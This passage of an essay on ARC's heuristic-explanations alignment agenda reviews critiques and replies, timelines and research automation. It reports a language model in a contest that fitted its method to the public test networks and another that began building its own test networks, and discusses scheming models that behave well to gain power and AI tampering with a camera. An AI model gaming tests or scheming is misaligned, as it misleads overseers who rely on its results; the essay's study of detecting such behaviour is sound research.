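A model's success may also depend on things outside it, such as a Python interpreter, the contents of websites or the behaviour of people. In 2025 ARC answered that the explanation should include whatever the model has learned about them. Matolcsi objected that such an explanation might show only why the model predicts that it will succeed, whereas ARC wants to know why it actually succeeds.

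People often explain events by somebody's goals. For example, there will be food in the shop tomorrow because competent employees have the job of stocking the shelves. Matolcsi expects that explanations of AI behaviour will need steps like this, but such steps can hide the problem ARC wants to detect. The explanation that a competent AI aims to make a diamond appear on camera applies equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the camera.

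Christiano's 2026 reply relies on separating facts about the data, which ARC would learn, from the network's computation, which ARC would explain. Because training rewards the model only for reducing its loss, he expects the facts needed to predict that loss to include at least everything the model could have learned about its environment. ARC would still have to decide which facts to model. Christiano admits that this part of the plan has received less attention than the rest, but he thinks that if ARC fails, it will probably also fail in settings with no real data. This is a reason to postpone the problem, but postponing it leaves Matolcsi's main worry untested.

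### Explaining a scheme but not every quirk

Matolcsi's other main argument is that no obvious rule would direct the search towards scheming and away from irrelevant detail. Suppose a model behaves well in tests because it wants power and has worked out that good behaviour will help it get some. The search has to break the good behaviour down into that motive and that reasoning, while ignoring the model's many other quirks that nobody needs explained. The effect on performance can't guide the search, because a scheming model may perform exactly as well in training as an honest one.

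One idea at ARC was to trace backwards from the verdict of a slow catastrophe checker to the parts of the model that affect it, and explain only those parts. Matolcsi wrote that ARC had no actual plan for the tracing.

An ARC researcher replied that one could raise the same objection to ordinary training. Gradient descent memorises "Obama" but combines falling apples and falling pears into a general rule. Nobody specifies which it should do in each case, and it does both because both reduce the loss. A suitable loss for explanations might work in the same way, treating a fact as basic only where training does. Since deception involves reasoning by the model, the search for explanations would not treat good behaviour as a basic fact.

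Matolcsi still didn't see how this could work. Training favours simple models that predict well, but such models may be schemers. The search for explanations would have to reveal scheming even when it didn't affect performance, without using resources on other things that didn't affect performance.

Christiano's 2026 reply is that ARC no longer needs to choose. The estimator now has the form

G_m(X | π)

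where X is the quantity to estimate, π is the explanation and m is the computing budget. The explanation π has to contain all the structure that training put into the network. The estimator deals with unstructured detail by spending more computation, so π doesn't have to mention it.

This solves the allocation problem by making the task much larger. The results on wide random networks give some reason to think that computation can handle the unstructured part. The structured part has little comparable evidence, since ARC has not yet explained even a trained network with 432 parameters. Christiano described the new answers as bolder and easier to prove wrong, and said they might not reassure Matolcsi, who replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

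Matolcsi put the full plan's chance of success at roughly zero, while he said his colleagues usually gave it 10 to 20 per cent. He acknowledged that his estimate might sound overconfident. He also said that any higher number would have made him feel obliged to keep working at ARC because so much was at stake, so the figure partly reflects his decision to leave. But he would be extremely impressed, and would have some hope for realistic models, if ARC found one method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. AlgZoo, which covers four tasks, could provide this test.

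### Vaintrob's criticism and change of mind

Dmitry Vaintrob's original objection was more basic: by the end of his time at ARC, he thought its researchers were wrong to look for a single formal language that combined proofs with assumptions of independence. The twin-prime estimate uses both, but he saw this as a coincidence. DNA interests both chemists and information theorists, but that doesn't mean the two subjects must be parts of one theory. Perhaps independence is often a good guess in mathematics just because simple models often work.

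Vaintrob changed his mind in 2025, after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson led him to reconsider the no-coincidence principle. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 far more often than expected. Part of the reason may be logical, such as a section of the circuit that can never output 0. Another part may be statistical, such as a last layer with more OR gates than AND gates, which makes 1s more likely. A complete explanation has to combine both parts, so a language that can express both is useful. Vaintrob now considers this a real problem, distinct from ordinary statistics.

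He still expects any fully general version to fail because of hidden keys and unprovable statements. He thought ARC's results so far were not exciting enough to show that the field was productive, and he wanted more work on specific systems. In a discussion with Jacob Hilton, he asked which independence assumptions would suit a network that recognises the texture of a cat's fur. As far as he knew, nobody had a guess. He also objected to basing an entire alignment plan on heuristic arguments, and compared this to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to derive all of physics from simple grid-based programs.

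Hilton said this was probably the best critique of the agenda since ARC began working on heuristic explanations, and agreed that ARC had focused too much on one version of the idea. ARC has since studied particular systems in detail, as Vaintrob wanted, but mostly networks with random weights. Such networks don't recognise anything, so the question about the cat remains open.

### What a complete explanation would not decide

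We could understand a network's computation perfectly and still not know which behaviour is good. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argued that alignment is a relationship between a model, the people it serves, their intentions and the circumstances, so we can't tell from the weights alone whether a model is aligned. For example, whether an employee has done what a manager wanted depends on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, who else was affected and whether the employee could have asked. There are also endless ways to simplify a full explanation of a model, and the explanation doesn't determine which version preserves the difference between helpful correction and manipulation.

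The objection is limited, since the commenter accepted that explanations could provide strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system had accessed forbidden data or taken an irreversible action without confirmation. Christiano asks what an investigation would find, so people make the judgment and the estimator only has to predict their findings. Preventing a takeover may therefore not require a theory of good behaviour. But training a model to serve people well requires some account of what they want, and Mike Winer of ARC thinks ARC is years away from being able to test its techniques for that.

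*ARC's research agenda*, an unsigned critique by a mathematician whom ARC had turned down for a research programme, raises a related problem with data. Winer's plan to learn about a model's inputs from samples assumes that nothing has optimised those inputs, but other AI systems now write many of them, either directly or through users who paste in their output. The critique accepts that sampling such inputs would still work, but argues that the samples reveal less about human preferences.

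### The deadline

Christiano's own forecasts leave little time. OpenAI has predicted that AI may be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimates that this will take several months to several years. In November 2026 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that, without a slowdown, there was a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. ARC might need most of that year just to learn that its approach had failed. Success would take longer, because after the AlgZoo models ARC would still have to deal with large networks, real data and the definition of good behaviour.

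ARC's methods also have to be ready before a developer starts training a model, because the explanation has to start with the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text. Matolcsi pointed out that a company might keep training a base model from years earlier, and thought ARC might then have to ask the company to start again from scratch. Other commenters asked whether the plan could cover systems that keep learning after deployment, or many agents that interact over long periods. One warned that a compact explanation of how an AI system does something could also help developers build more efficient systems, which would leave ARC less time to develop its methods.

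Other researchers have moved towards work with quicker results. Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand networks completely, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says it now puts more emphasis on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey's reasons include investigations of recent misbehaviour and a concern that models increasingly reason without writing their thoughts down. These reasons concern urgency and don't show that complete explanations are impossible.

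Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same shortage of time. If existing methods fail, he expects other safety measures to provide months or years of extra time rather than decades. People will spend much of that time on immediate threats, so they will have little attention left for ambitious theory that nobody has prepared. He also thinks current theory is likely to remain relevant. He considers his 2016 account of what advanced AI might look like a good description of AI in 2026, and he expects the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years.

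At least one funder has made a similar argument for preparing alternatives. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* supports foundational work that doesn't depend on the same assumptions as current methods, in case those methods don't scale. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that covers subjects such as computational complexity theory. This supports ARC's type of research but doesn't assess ARC itself. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* records a two-year, $1.25 million grant from Open Philanthropy in November 2022, just as ARC was publishing its first work on heuristic arguments. No funder appears to have published a detailed assessment of the agenda since then.

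### Could AI systems do the research?

Shallow Review estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work full-time on heuristic explanations. A group this small could benefit greatly from automation. When Christiano returned, ARC advertised for an automation lead to build better tools, get access to models and computing power, and automate ARC's work as quickly as possible. Christiano wrote that language models could increasingly do the technical work, though at that point this meant researchers using AI assistance extensively.

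The estimation contest was partly an experiment in automation, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) encouraged participants to use language models as much as they liked. Its researchers thought some of their core problems had become suitable for automation because a program could score each attempt. Many warm-up entries appeared to come from people working with language models. The best seemed to be variations on ARC's own third-order algorithm, combined with small trained networks that took the cumulant estimates as input. In Phase 2, 504aldo also used Claude, but only for the code.

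One contestant in Phase 1 left almost all the research to language models. One model improved its score by fitting its method to the public test networks, and the contestant discovered this only by asking another model to check the work. A different model later began making its own test networks, and the contestant banned the use of those networks for evaluation. The models documented 69 failed ideas, which could save other researchers a lot of time, but three of their analysis programs contained a mistake that had reversed at least one verdict.

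Such errors are manageable when a final test on new networks can expose them, but more serious when the aim is to understand why a method works. The Alignment Research Center says in its prize rules that it is less interested in code that a language model has optimised until nobody can follow it. It also asks participants to label a language model's explanations as guesswork if they haven't checked them.

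Automation therefore seems most useful for designing estimators, where accuracy and compute use provide a clear score. Winer thinks this work is also easy to divide among outside groups. One could take transformers, for example, and another a model from physics. The problems with real data are harder to hand over because they still require too much background. Choosing what to align a model to requires someone who understands both ARC's methods and the wider field, and Winer knows of few such people. ARC also has no automatic test of whether an estimator is mechanistic, because it has no formal definition of the word.

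Christiano thinks AI systems may remain poor at this kind of conceptual work even as they speed up everything else. They may produce "slop", his term for work optimised for short-term performance, and people may be unable to judge AI solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to trust them. But he told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and that the hope is for AI systems to find the solution themselves.
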